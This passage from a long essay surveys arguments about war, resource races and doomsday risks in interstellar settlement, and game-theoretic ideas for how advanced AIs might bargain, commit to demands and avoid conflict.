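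Townsend's reasoning also applies beyond Earth orbit. A civilization with billions of habitats is like a very large satellite constellation, while a civilization on one planet, as humanity would be at the start of the scramble, is like a single satellite.

### What the first arrival wins

The early period is more dangerous because defense gets easier later. If nobody can conquer a galaxy once someone has settled it, each galaxy goes to whoever takes it first. Millidge expects short wars where rival settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time, and little fighting afterwards. He also says an early civilization should claim as much as it can, because latecomers can't take it away.

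The race might begin in our own solar system. Davidson (2025) argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that a country could come to dominate the world economy by seizing unclaimed resources in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so collectors that caught a thousandth of that output would gather more than a million times as much energy as the Earth receives.

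Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If it couldn't, space would help a dominant country stay dominant but would not make a country dominant.

Accelerating growth could turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one. Suppose the leading country has 60% of world output, the other countries have 40%, the two sides don't trade, and each side's growth rate is proportional to its size. By the time the leader has grown a hundredfold, the others have not quite tripled, and the leader has 98% of the total. If both had grown at the same rate, the split would still be 60:40. Davidson thinks even a single company might outgrow the rest of the world. He considers this less likely than a country doing so, but "strikingly plausible".

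Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, treats settling the solar system as the second stage and warns that one actor could outgrow everyone else by taking the solar system's resources. A commenter, apparently Davidson, replied that Earth may have so much room for growth that one actor would gain a decisive advantage before going to space. Another reader thought that if AI had not already decided the matter, whoever first started surrounding the Sun with collectors would have a good chance of winning. This reader guessed that construction might start in 10 to 35 years, but gave no calculation.

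If rivals expected to be outgrown, they would have reason to act early. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that even a small nation with a big enough head start in AI could outgrow everyone else, as long as the others didn't attack it or cut off its trade. Such a shift in power is the classic setting for preventive war. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war would jump from 60% to 98% along with its share of output. By Powell's condition, the others would do better to attack first if war destroyed less than about 28% of the prize. If the prize is the whole cosmic endowment, even a war that ruined the Earth might destroy less than that, as long as the winner could still settle space.

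The yearly risk of war is therefore probably highest during the scramble, but a smaller risk over a much longer time could still add up to more. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 adds up to about 10% over a 1,000-year scramble, while a yearly chance of one in a billion adds up to near certainty over 10 billion years. The scramble is the larger danger only if the risk falls almost to zero once everyone has settled. Millidge's argument supports such a fall for wars between galaxies, but much less for wars within one.

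### Burning the cosmic commons

Even a race without violence could waste a great deal. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson imagined settlers who spread by launching seeds, ships that can each start a colony. Nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, so each star goes to whoever lands first. The colonies act independently, their goals vary, and the process lasts long enough for the fastest settlers to take over the frontier.

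Suppose each frontier colony launches a trillion seeds and ten of them survive to found new colonies. This can't last, because some colonies will launch a little sooner or send their seeds a little farther. Fewer of their seeds survive, but as long as more than one does, their descendants multiply while pulling ahead of everyone else. The pressure stops only when an average of one seed from each colony survives, so that *N*/*A* = 1, where *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches and one in *A* survives the trip. Of the strategies that meet this condition, colonies at the frontier will use the one with the highest average speed, counting the time they spend growing between launches.

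Almost everything a frontier colony builds is therefore lost on the way. Colonies would also devote enormous resources to tougher seeds. In Hanson's example, a seed that penetrates twice as far through the hazards of space is worth a million ordinary ones.

Colonists left behind the frontier keep their ancestors' values, so they use what they have to try to catch up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that take too long to exploit, perhaps including most starlight, stay unused, and slower settlers could use them later. Hanson wanted to explain why our part of the universe looks empty, and his model allows for a wave of settlers that passed through long ago and left little trace.

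When Hanson discussed the idea by email in 1998, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions and not in their interiors. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay free of it for long but said someone would have to model it. Another correspondent expected squatters to follow close behind the pioneers, which Hanson called plausible but had not modeled. Less would be lost if those squatters wanted to stay and live well.

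### How much would a race burn?

Carl Shulman argued on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) that settlers with good values could race as hard as anyone and stop racing later. He imagined "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives, starting out near "Locusts", who care only about expanding. The instruction to create happy lives once the race is over would add very little to a probe's mass, and Shulman guessed that it might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind when the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years.

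The expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so the race ends before that tiny gap matters. In an endless universe, even a gap that small would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals. Settlers also have less reason to burn resources for speed as the reachable galaxies fill up. A commenter who seems to be Hanson agreed that this could work for settlers who controlled much of the initial frontier, but said it required "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

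Sandberg (2018) calculated in *Space races* how fast a group could send probes if it made a fraction *f* of its matter into probes and converted the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The probes would travel at √(1 − *f*²) of the speed of light, which is 99.5% if the group uses 90% of its matter as energy and 99.995% if it uses 99%. On a trip of a billion light-years, the faster probes would arrive about 5 million years earlier, which could still decide a race. But dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel, so beyond some speed extra energy stops being useful.

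Reaching very high speeds takes little compared with what there is to win. By Sandberg's formula, the matter in one solar system could launch about 50,000 tons of probes toward each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at 96% of the speed of light. (Sandberg's own figure is a tenth of this, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

Rivals that have reached the speed limit can still spend more by sending extra probes to a star. If each group's chance of getting the star equaled its share of the probes, as in the simplest contest model, two equal rivals would together be willing to spend half of the prize's value, and ten would be willing to spend nine tenths. At the start, though, they would have only one solar system to spend, which is a negligible part of the endowment.

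Hanson and Sandberg reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different travel distances. In Hanson's model, the frontier advances through many generations of colonies, each under the same pressure to spend everything. Sandberg's probes fly straight to distant galaxies, so there are few generations and little time for the most reckless settlers to take over. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson expected faster and riskier probes to make longer and longer journeys, which brings his view closer to Sandberg's. If such long trips are feasible, a race might consume a few solar systems.

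The larger danger is who wins the scramble. Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send a faster probe to every target the poorer one chooses, and so take everything. The poorer group's best hope is to launch early and in secret.

A group that stops to gather resources can sometimes reach a distant star before one that goes there directly. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources travels directly to a star 200 light-years away at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55% of the speed of light at first, but it gathers resources from nearby stars, travels faster from there, and arrives after 214 years. The richer group could have prevented this by taking the nearby stars itself, so both sides have a reason to fight over the nearest stars, where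 defense is weakest.

### Waiting, or dividing the sky first

Physics leaves plenty of time to reach an agreement. By Ord's figures, a pause of 1,000 years would lose about one five-millionth of the reachable universe. For someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity, a pause of that length that cut the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would gain, in expectation, about 50,000 times as much as it lost.

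Waiting can make sense even for a power that only wants to win. Sandberg calculates that, on a trip of a billion light-years at close to light speed, a probe can make up for a year's delay by travelling faster by about a billionth of the speed of light. Rational rivals might therefore all wait until their technology stops improving.

Nobody can coordinate settlers who have lost contact with each other, so Sandberg warns that settlement could cause major waste if there are no ground rules by then, or bad ones. Hanson (2008) likewise says that whether our descendants plunder the frontier or settle it carefully depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era". The rules could ban launches beyond the solar system for a fixed time, or assign each power its own part of the sky before anyone leaves.

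One objection is that cheating would be easy, because a single self-copying probe could settle a whole galaxy. Over very long distances, the others might still overtake a cheat's probe. If it launched 1,000 years early toward a galaxy a billion light-years away, a pursuer could arrive first if it traveled faster by about a millionth of the speed of light. That wouldn't work if the cheat's probe already flew at the speed limit, or for nearby stars, where a lead of 1,000 years would be decisive.

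A pause would also favor whoever is ahead. If everyone waits until technology matures, the richest group wins Sandberg's race completely, so poorer groups have a reason to break the pause unless it guarantees them a share. The richest group has little reason to grant that share if it expects to win everything. The others can bargain only by threatening war, and that threat is strongest while the groups still live close together. An agreement would be easier to reach before anyone knew who would lead.

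If Millidge is right that humanity should leave its planets soon for safety, a ban on settlement would also prolong the time when one attack could kill everyone. The rules could allow habitats around the Sun and forbid claims on other stars. But if Davidson is right, the solar system's resources may let one power pull ahead of the rest, so a ban that covered only other stars might come too late.

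## What if the enemy does not want the resources?

Most reasons for expecting peace in space assume that attackers want resources. A power that wants galaxies can settle for a share, or give up when an attack would use more resources than it would gain. A power that would rather destroy a galaxy than live in it, or would ruin itself to destroy a neighbor it hates, has no such reason to stop. Some imaginable weapons would also let one small group destroy everyone's resources at once.

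### When agreement cannot help

In his July 2025 talk on locust-like values, Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In an arms race, or a race that burns stars for speed, all the rivals would be better off with smaller arsenals or a slower pace, so they have a common interest in an agreement, however hard it is to reach. In other contests, some values make their holders better competitors, and the winners have no reason to agree to anything.

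People who expect good values to compete successfully often rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that a group with good values can do as well as any rival with equal resources, because it can copy whatever the rival does. For example, a utilitarian and an AI that wants only paperclips both need stars, ships and weapons, and differ only in what they finally build. If the assumption is right, a group that starts with 90% of the resources should end up with about 90%. Shulman's Eudaimonians, who race as hard as anyone and create happy lives afterwards, are strategy stealers.

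An enemy with locust-like values would rather burn resources than keep them. On reaching a new galaxy, locusts might burn most of it to get to the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker would not copy this, because they would have nothing left to use. They could also promise each other not to do it, but locusts have no reason to make such a promise.

A small advantage in speed can matter a great deal. Suppose two groups start a distance *d* apart, each star goes to whoever arrives first, and the locusts always travel *k* times as fast. By an original calculation, the slower group can settle only a sphere with a radius of

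*dk* / (*k*² − 1).

If the locusts expand 1% faster than the group, they seal it inside a sphere whose radius is about 50 times the starting distance between them. For a group that started 10 light-years from the locusts, the radius would be about 500 light-years.

This assumes that the locusts keep their lead at every step. If probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, as in Sandberg's calculations, a group with good values could burn a few solar systems at the start, match the locusts' speed, and keep every galaxy it reached. So the locusts' advantage depends on how often settlers have to stop and burn resources to travel further.

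Locusts may also value weapons for their own sake. In the simplest contest model, a power facing an equal rival that spends everything on arms does best to spend about 41% on arms, and ends up with 17% of what it started with instead of the usual half. If nine tenths of its output is impossible to seize, it does best to spend nothing on arms, give up the exposed tenth, and keep 90%. These are also original calculations. The harm therefore depends mostly on how much the locusts can seize.

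Good values could bring other handicaps. Carlsmith mentions refusing to lie or cheat, needing to protect frail biological humans, and spending resources to keep values from drifting. A reader added that a race to launch probes would favor people who don't stop to reflect.

Carlsmith concedes that the locust example is "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick the opponent from every possible set of values, and it would be surprising if none of them gave an advantage. The example doesn't show that anyone will actually hold such values, but he sees some pressure in their direction, since a group that comes to value growth for its own sake may outgrow groups that don't. Settlers who kept locusts out of their own civilization could also meet alien ones. Carlsmith accepts that they would then lose or get drawn into an arms race, but he suspects that life is so rare that there are no aliens to meet.

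He is less sure that a universe of locusts would be worthless. Locusts have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and they might be conscious. This could reduce the moral loss, but the galaxies they burned would still be gone.

### An 80% chance and a 20% loss

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require limits on some kinds of competition. The commenter who put the chance of defense dominance at 80%, and the expected loss to unchecked locusts at 20%, disputed this. The commenter argued that distance makes attacks slow and resource-intensive, so whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small fraction of what they hold.

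The second number follows from the first if locusts destroy everything when defense is weak and nothing when it is strong:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 0% = 20%.

Both extremes are doubtful. The second leaves out the resources spent on staying safe. It also leaves out galaxies that nobody has reached yet, because a strong defense protects only what a power already holds. If locusts reached 30% of the galaxies first and burned them, the expected loss would be 44% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). But the calculation assumes that powerful locusts will exist. If the chance of that were only one in four, the original 20% would fall to 5%.

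The commenter's 80% is a judgment, not a calculated figure. Carlsmith, who says he is no expert on the physics, remarked that people keep telling him they are confident of defense dominance, and he sounded surprised. A single probability also doesn't show how much distance matters. Under Millidge's argument, defenders have a large advantage between galaxies but only a slight one between neighboring stars, so locusts that arose among the first settlers would be much more dangerous than locusts from Andromeda.

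The commenter agreed that the world would need serious precautions wherever defense turned out to be weak, and until anyone knew whether it was. Defense dominance, as defined here, covers only attackers who want to take resources. The commenter treated weapons that destroy everything without capturing it as a separate danger, and put the chance that the worst of them, vacuum decay, can be triggered at about 40%. If that chance is independent of whether defense dominates, and somebody would always use such a weapon once it existed, the chance of escaping both dangers is 48% (0.8 × 0.6) and the expected loss is 52%.

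### Attackers who accept a loss

Millidge allows that an attacker with ideological motives might keep up a long campaign that makes no economic sense. Sandberg's radical negative utilitarians, who would attack a neighbor to end the suffering it causes, are one example. Retaliation might not deter them if they cared more about ending the suffering than about surviving. (A power that threatens destruction in order to win concessions is different, because it does want something.)

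How much a siege would waste depends on how much energy defenders need to stop each projectile. Suppose fanatics in Andromeda spent half of their galaxy's output on kilogram-sized projectiles forever. If defenders could stop each one with a thousandth of its energy, as estimated earlier, the siege would use up 0.05% of an equal defender's output. If they needed a tenth of its energy, the siege would use up 5%. The fanatics would waste far more of their own galaxy's output than of their victim's, but the half they spent would also count toward the universe's total loss.

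Attackers could also keep sweeping the whole galactic disc with lasers, but each pass would take millions of years. Survivors could rebuild between passes, so the attacks would cause repeated losses but not extermination.

Millidge expects a war like this to be visible across much of the universe, which might lead other civilizations to intervene, though they would need millions of years to arrive.

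### Weapons that spread by themselves

An attacker using a weapon that spreads by itself does not need a galaxy's energy. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) lists dangers that might destroy a civilization of any size once someone started them. He roughly estimates how likely each is to be physically possible, and how likely it is to be fatal if it happened.

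| Danger | Possible? | Fatal to a galactic civilization? | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | It may be possible in nature but impossible to trigger |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | An advanced civilization might contain it |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Defenders could destroy them early |
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% | It would have to overcome strong defenses |

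Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. A bubble of lower-energy space would release energy in proportion to its volume, while its wall would take energy in proportion to its surface. A bubble of radius *R* therefore has a total energy of

4π*R*²σ − (4/3)π*R*³ε,

where σ is the energy in each unit of wall and ε is the energy that each unit of volume releases. If the radius is below 2σ/ε, the bubble shrinks and vanishes. Above that, it grows at nearly the speed of light and tears apart all the matter it meets. Nobody could see it coming in time to do anything.

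Stone's follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, suggests that starting a bubble would take an experiment using at least the energy of a star. Terrorists on Earth couldn't do that, but a civilization that owned stars easily could. Cosmic rays have been colliding at energies far above those of any human accelerator for billions of years, apparently without starting a bubble nearby, so an ordinary laboratory is very unlikely to start one by accident. These collisions are weaker evidence that a device designed to start one would fail.

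Lukas Finnveden, replying to Stone, pointed out that the 50% came from a survey about whether decay is possible in principle, and that the same survey gave a much lower probability that technology could cause it. Stone answered that a sufficiently advanced technology can cause anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kg, which physicists can describe but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg. Finnveden is right that the laws of physics can permit things no technology could achieve, but his example doesn't show that vacuum decay is one of them.

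Strange matter would consist of three kinds of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, packed together without separate nuclei. Some physicists have proposed that it is more stable than ordinary matter and could convert whatever it touches. Colliding neutron stars might scatter specks of it, but they have been colliding for billions of years and the sky is still full of ordinary stars, which suggests that any natural specks are rare or harmless. Strange matter would also travel more slowly than light, so people would have some chance to see it spreading and keep away.

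An attacker might trigger a supernova by adding enough mass to a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun. The blast would ruin that star's own system but would not spread to other stars. By an original estimate, the flash would boil away only about a centimeter of ice at a distance of 10 light-years. To ruin a galaxy, an attacker would have to repeat this millions of times. Stone lists supernovae among the threats that a civilization outgrows as it spreads.

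Self-replicating machines need no new physics. The novelist Charlie Stross imagined a hostile civilization launching a single probe that copies itself and burns every planet with signs of technology. Finnveden notes that this scenario catches victims before they are advanced, whereas an advanced civilization could watch for such machines. Timing would decide the result, because a 1,000-ton seed that kept doubling would match the Earth's mass after about 62 doublings but would weigh no more than a small asteroid after 30. Stone argues that a machine able to study a defense and redesign itself will always get past it eventually, but admits that most people he has talked to disagree. Defenders could also redesign their weapons.

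Stone says the whole list, which also includes more exotic items such as time travel, makes it "extremely likely" that at least one danger is real. His numbers imply this if the items are independent. But several items depend on attackers beating defenders, and one, the collapse of society, doesn't spread by itself. Without these, the probability that at least one danger is real is about 71%. If every speculative item apart from vacuum decay gets 1%, which Stone calls the conservative choice, the probability is about 52%, nearly all of it from vacuum decay. His case therefore depends mainly on whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay.

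### Each new settlement is another chance

Settling other stars normally makes a civilization safer, because one disaster can't reach every world. Stone argues that weapons like these reverse the effect. Each independent settlement adds someone who might use them, by accident or on purpose, and he thinks the likeliest motive is a wish to end great suffering. If one settlement triggers a disaster with probability *p* per century, the chance that *N* settlements avoid it for *T* centuries is

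(1 − *p*)ᴺᵀ,

which falls toward zero as *N* and *T* grow.

In a comment on the post, Ord offered a simple model of the trade-off. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself, and survivors on other planets can resettle it. Each also has a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying everyone. With *N* planets, the total extinction risk per century is roughly 0.1ᴺ + *N*/1,000,000 while *N* is small.

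| Number of planets | Chance that everyone dies, per century |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1 million | 63% |

The parameters are arbitrary, as Ord says, but almost any choice produces a safest size, beyond which each new world adds more danger than protection. A galaxy with 100 billion settled systems could keep the total risk of destruction to 1% per century only if each system's chance of causing it was about one in 10 trillion. For a 90% chance of lasting 10 billion years, each system's chance per century would have to be about one in 10²⁰.

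Ord also suggested ways to avoid multiplying the danger, such as settlements that contain only machines or happy minds with no power over the world outside. He doubted that a larger population in one well-governed system would add as much risk as a larger number of independent systems. Finnveden thinks AI monitors could travel with the settlers.

The formula also treats the risk from each settlement as independent. Michael St. Jules, another commenter, objected that much of our uncertainty applies to all settlements at once. We may live in a universe where vacuum decay can't be triggered, in which case a trillion attempts would be as harmless as one. If there is a 40% chance that it can be triggered, the total risk approaches 40% as settlements multiply but never exceeds it. That is still an enormous expected loss, but not the near certainty Stone claims.

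Distance also limits the damage, because a vacuum bubble cannot travel faster than light. By Ord's figures on cosmic expansion, a bubble that started at Earth a billion years from now could reach about 80% of the galaxies that ships leaving today could reach. One that started in 10 billion years could reach only about 20%. Settlers in galaxies beyond the bubble's reach would be safe from Earth, but not from one another until expansion had separated their galaxy groups.

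If other civilizations exist, they could start a bubble too. Stone concludes that in that case "there is no long-term future". Our survival is weak evidence against this conclusion, since observers can exist only where no bubble has reached.

### Would distant descendants fear each other?

In *Space colonization and suffering risks*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2018, the philosopher Émile P. Torres reached a similar conclusion without relying on a doomsday weapon. Torres argues that settlers on different worlds would evolve, and redesign themselves, into different species with different minds, religions and politics. These species would find one another hard to understand and live too far apart for any government to keep the peace between them. Deterrence would be unreliable because it depends on each side judging correctly what the other fears and can do. Each species would therefore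 have a reason to strike first.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale settlement of space would raise the risk of human extinction. As Stone recalls the argument, the point of no return is a self-sustaining colony on Mars, because its culture would drift away from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control what it did.

Milan Ćirković, who worked on the aestivation hypothesis with Sandberg and Armstrong, replied to Torres in the same journal in 2019. He agreed that strategists should take the risk of vast suffering seriously, but was not persuaded that settling space would lead to a war of all against all. He thought the greater danger was that people would believe this prediction and delay or prevent settlement, which he considered humanity's only long-term option.

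Torres is right that deterrence is harder among strangers. Threatening to destroy an enemy's home star does little to deter an enemy that doesn't value the star, and a victim may not be able to tell who attacked. But a power with strong defenses doesn't need to know what its neighbors fear. If Millidge is right about the physics, Torres's argument is weak between galaxies and much stronger between nearby stars, where a first strike might succeed.

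Distant species may also have little to fight about. Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, observes that trade can give states reasons to quarrel as well as to keep the peace, and that Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war because they hardly interact. He adds that the slowness of weapons is little comfort if they eventually arrive. The comparison also fails for a vacuum bubble, which would destroy neighbors who had never dealt with the people who started it.

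## Would advanced AIs settle disputes more cheaply than states do?

Torres expects settlers on distant worlds to fear one another because they can't read each other's intentions and have no government to hold them to their promises. Advanced AIs might overcome both problems, since an AI could let a rival read its code and could build successors that have to keep its promises. But the same abilities make threats more believable and could let two AIs lock themselves into demands that can't both be met.

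*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, cites Fearon and Powell for the view that rational agents fail to cooperate only because of secrets (information problems) or promises that nobody can enforce (commitment problems). AIs that solved both problems would have little reason to fight unless they reasoned badly or wanted war for its own sake.

### Promises written in code

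Two powers in a Prisoner's Dilemma can each cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each power does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Better communication would not help, because neither side lacks any information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no commitment by one side alone leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

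A conditional promise does work. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which players send programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. If both sides send it, each gets 3. A side that sends any other program gets at most 2, because its opponent's program cheats. Neither side therefore gains by switching.

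Code like this could stop a preventive war, which breaks out because nobody can hold a rising power to a promise of lasting concessions. If that power could write the promise into every successor it builds, both sides would do better than by fighting. Lotteries for things that can't be divided would work too, because the loser's code would stop it from fighting over the result. The two sides wouldn't need a referee to draw the lot, because they could use the same natural source of randomness, as the players can in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023).

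A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would not cooperate with a rival whose code differed by a single comment. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, proposed a more tolerant program. With a small probability it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. If that probability is 5%, this happens after 20 levels on average, and the program at each level above then copies the cooperation.

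All of this assumes that the code each player shows is the code it runs, which DiGiovanni and Clifton call an obstacle. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that a player may hide part of its code or change it after the inspection. A neural network's commitments are also hard to read from its numerical parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained AIs could read one another's commitments unless their developers had worked together.

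Distance makes inspecting another AI less useful. An AI in Andromeda could send a copy of itself to the Milky Way, but the copy would show what its sender was like at least 2.5 million years earlier. Reading an AI's code also doesn't reveal a fleet the AI doesn't know about, so even honest code would rule out secret arms buildups only if the AI knew everything its side owned.

### Showing strength without showing weak points

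States that can prove how strong they are may still choose not to if the proof would also expose a vulnerability. Without that risk, one might expect them all to reveal their strength, because a rival would take silence as a sign of weakness. The strongest would reveal themselves first, then the next strongest, and so on. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how this can fail, using an example adapted from the political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. A country may be strong or weak, and has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to measure its strength would find the weak point too.

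In an example with made-up numbers, the disputed territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that it is weak. Country 1's best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country 2 would accept, so there is a 20% chance of war. A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from that war. It could get 0.7 by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but it might then lose 0.2 to a sneak attack on its weak point, so it keeps them out.

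The remedy is a program that discloses its secrets only to a program committed to the deal. Country 2's program would open its files only to one bound to grant 0.7 to a strong opponent and leave the weak point alone. Both sides would then be 0.1 better off than in the war, and a weak country 2 would still get 0.2. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure if the others set out to punish it, including all such outcomes that waste nothing. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the parties will choose, and they may disagree about that.

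Their practical version uses Oesterheld's trick, which leaves a little room for cheating. If the program cooperates outright with probability ε, and *u* is the most any player could win, a cheat can gain at most

*u* × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1).

At ε = 1% that is about 2% of *u*.

An AI that shows a rival its code may reveal its secrets too. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself into a sealed box. The copies read each other completely and report only what their programs decided. If one tries to send out anything the other side's program refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Both sides would have to trust the box, though this may be easier than trusting each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their scheme an ideal standard that neither current AI systems nor human institutions can meet.

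### One successor for two masters

Two rivals could go further and build a single superintelligence to serve both. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post from March 2026, a reader proposed that the United States and China jointly build a "consensus" superintelligence. The reader worried that continued rivalry in space would lead to war, threats and a race that uses up the shared resources of space.

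The successor could serve each side in proportion to its chance of winning a war, for example by spending 60% of the resources on A's goals and 40% on B's. A and B would then no longer need arms against each other. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues for compromise between rivals with different values.

The agreed proportions have to be written into the successor's goals with some care. If it simply adds up both sides' wishes, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, and both value resources in proportion to their quantity, it will give A everything, because each star counts for 0.6 in A's hands and only 0.4 in B's. To divide the stars 60:40 it could instead choose A's share, *x*, to maximize

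*x*⁰·⁶ × (1 − *x*)⁰·⁴,

which is largest at *x* = 0.6.

Sometimes one set of resources can serve both sides. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. The two might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. If each group thought such beings 90% as good as its own ideal, each would get 90% of what it wanted, instead of 60% and 40%. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this often works when both groups value resources in proportion to their quantity, because each would probably want something very specific. Similar values can also make a deal harder. Two people who both value worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

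They are more hopeful about trade in general. They expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, and they think huge numbers of AI delegates could find deals that nobody would notice today. They also list obstacles to such deals. If only a few people hold power, the right values may have no one to bargain for them. A majority could also ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly.

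AIs that loyally serve human rulers could still start wars that benefit only those rulers, but an AI whose copies all share one goal would not have this problem.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, described how the power to make binding commitments could backfire. Some agents choose only by expected consequences, even when a rival has caused their situation by behaving badly. Such an agent will give way to anyone who has already locked in a demand, because fighting would be worse. Every agent therefore wants to lock in its own demand first, and some will do so too soon.

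In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes a case where two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in 60% before either sees the other's commitment.

Suppose two equally strong rivals would split a prize worth 1 evenly if neither could bind itself to a demand. In a war, each would lose 0.3, leaving it with 0.2 on average. If only one locks in a demand for 60%, the other does better to accept 0.4 than to fight. Locking in therefore gains a side 0.1 if its rival has not done so and loses it 0.2 if the rival has, so it is worthwhile only when the rival's chance of locking in is below one third. If each locks in one third of the time, they go to war one time in nine and each ends up with about 0.47 on average,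 less than the 0.5 it would have had if neither could commit. If each side lost only 0.15 in a war, they would fight 44% of the time and end up with about 0.43 each. The ability to commit could therefore do more harm in space, where the losses from war may be small compared with the stakes.

The danger lasts as long as neither side can see what the other has done. That could be a fraction of a second for two AIs in one building, but it is years for neighboring stars and millions of years for neighboring galaxies. An AI could promise to drop its demand if it proved incompatible with the other side's. But the Center notes that a rival that saw this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each AI might keep its commitment unconditional.

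*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) gives a more encouraging result. In its model, two players bargain repeatedly, each agreement becomes the starting point for the next, and making a commitment lowers a player's payoff. A very patient player could gain a great deal by shifting the starting point. Even so, the model has equilibria in which both players commit to demanding half in almost every period and waste almost nothing, provided that they are patient and commitments lower their payoffs only slightly. This shows that peaceful bargaining can be stable, but not that AIs would reach it. They would also need many rounds of bargaining, which powers in distant galaxies may not have.

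An online post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally advised an AI to make its own commitment before simulating its rival, so that the rival could not influence the choice. In April 2025 the author added that the argument might have a fatal flaw, but still thought the method could stop a small overlap between two demands from ending in disaster.

### Different ideas of a fair share

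Two careful AIs could also fail to agree because each insists on what it considers fair. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.2 of the disputed value by fighting. Any peaceful share for A between 0.4 and 0.8 is better for both than war. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule, maximizes the product of what the two sides gain by not fighting, and here it gives A 0.6. An equal split gives A 0.5. If A will accept nothing below 0.6 and B nothing below 0.5, they fight over a difference of 0.1, although either rule would have left both better off.

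More intelligence need not remove this problem, because neither side has made a mistake. AIs that can copy themselves would find some rules even harder to accept. If fairness meant equal shares for every mind, a side could increase its claim by running more copies. The date of the bargain matters too. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in the Forethought essay that Nash bargaining today might satisfy many people with few resources, since beyond a certain point they don't care about having more of many of the things they want. If the same people became very rich, they might want ever more resources and be far harder to satisfy.

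### Extortion

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Bob, who cares deeply about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, both sides can agree that nobody is worse off. Such threats are more dangerous when Alice can commit to them in a way Bob can verify, because he can see that she is not bluffing.

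MacAskill and Moorhouse think extortion can do great harm even if nobody ever carries out a threat. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and so may lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. A legal system that banned such threats might solve the problem, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every party would agree to one or that it would last. They say they haven't studied threats closely. Little has been published on the subject, partly because writing about extortion might encourage it.

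A policy of never giving in to threats removes the reason to make them only if potential threateners know about it before they bind themselves. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, a threatener who knew about the policy would not bother, but one who had already committed to a threat, expecting some other policy, would be stuck with it. The policy therefore leads to the same race to commit first.

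### Fighting with a harmless substitute

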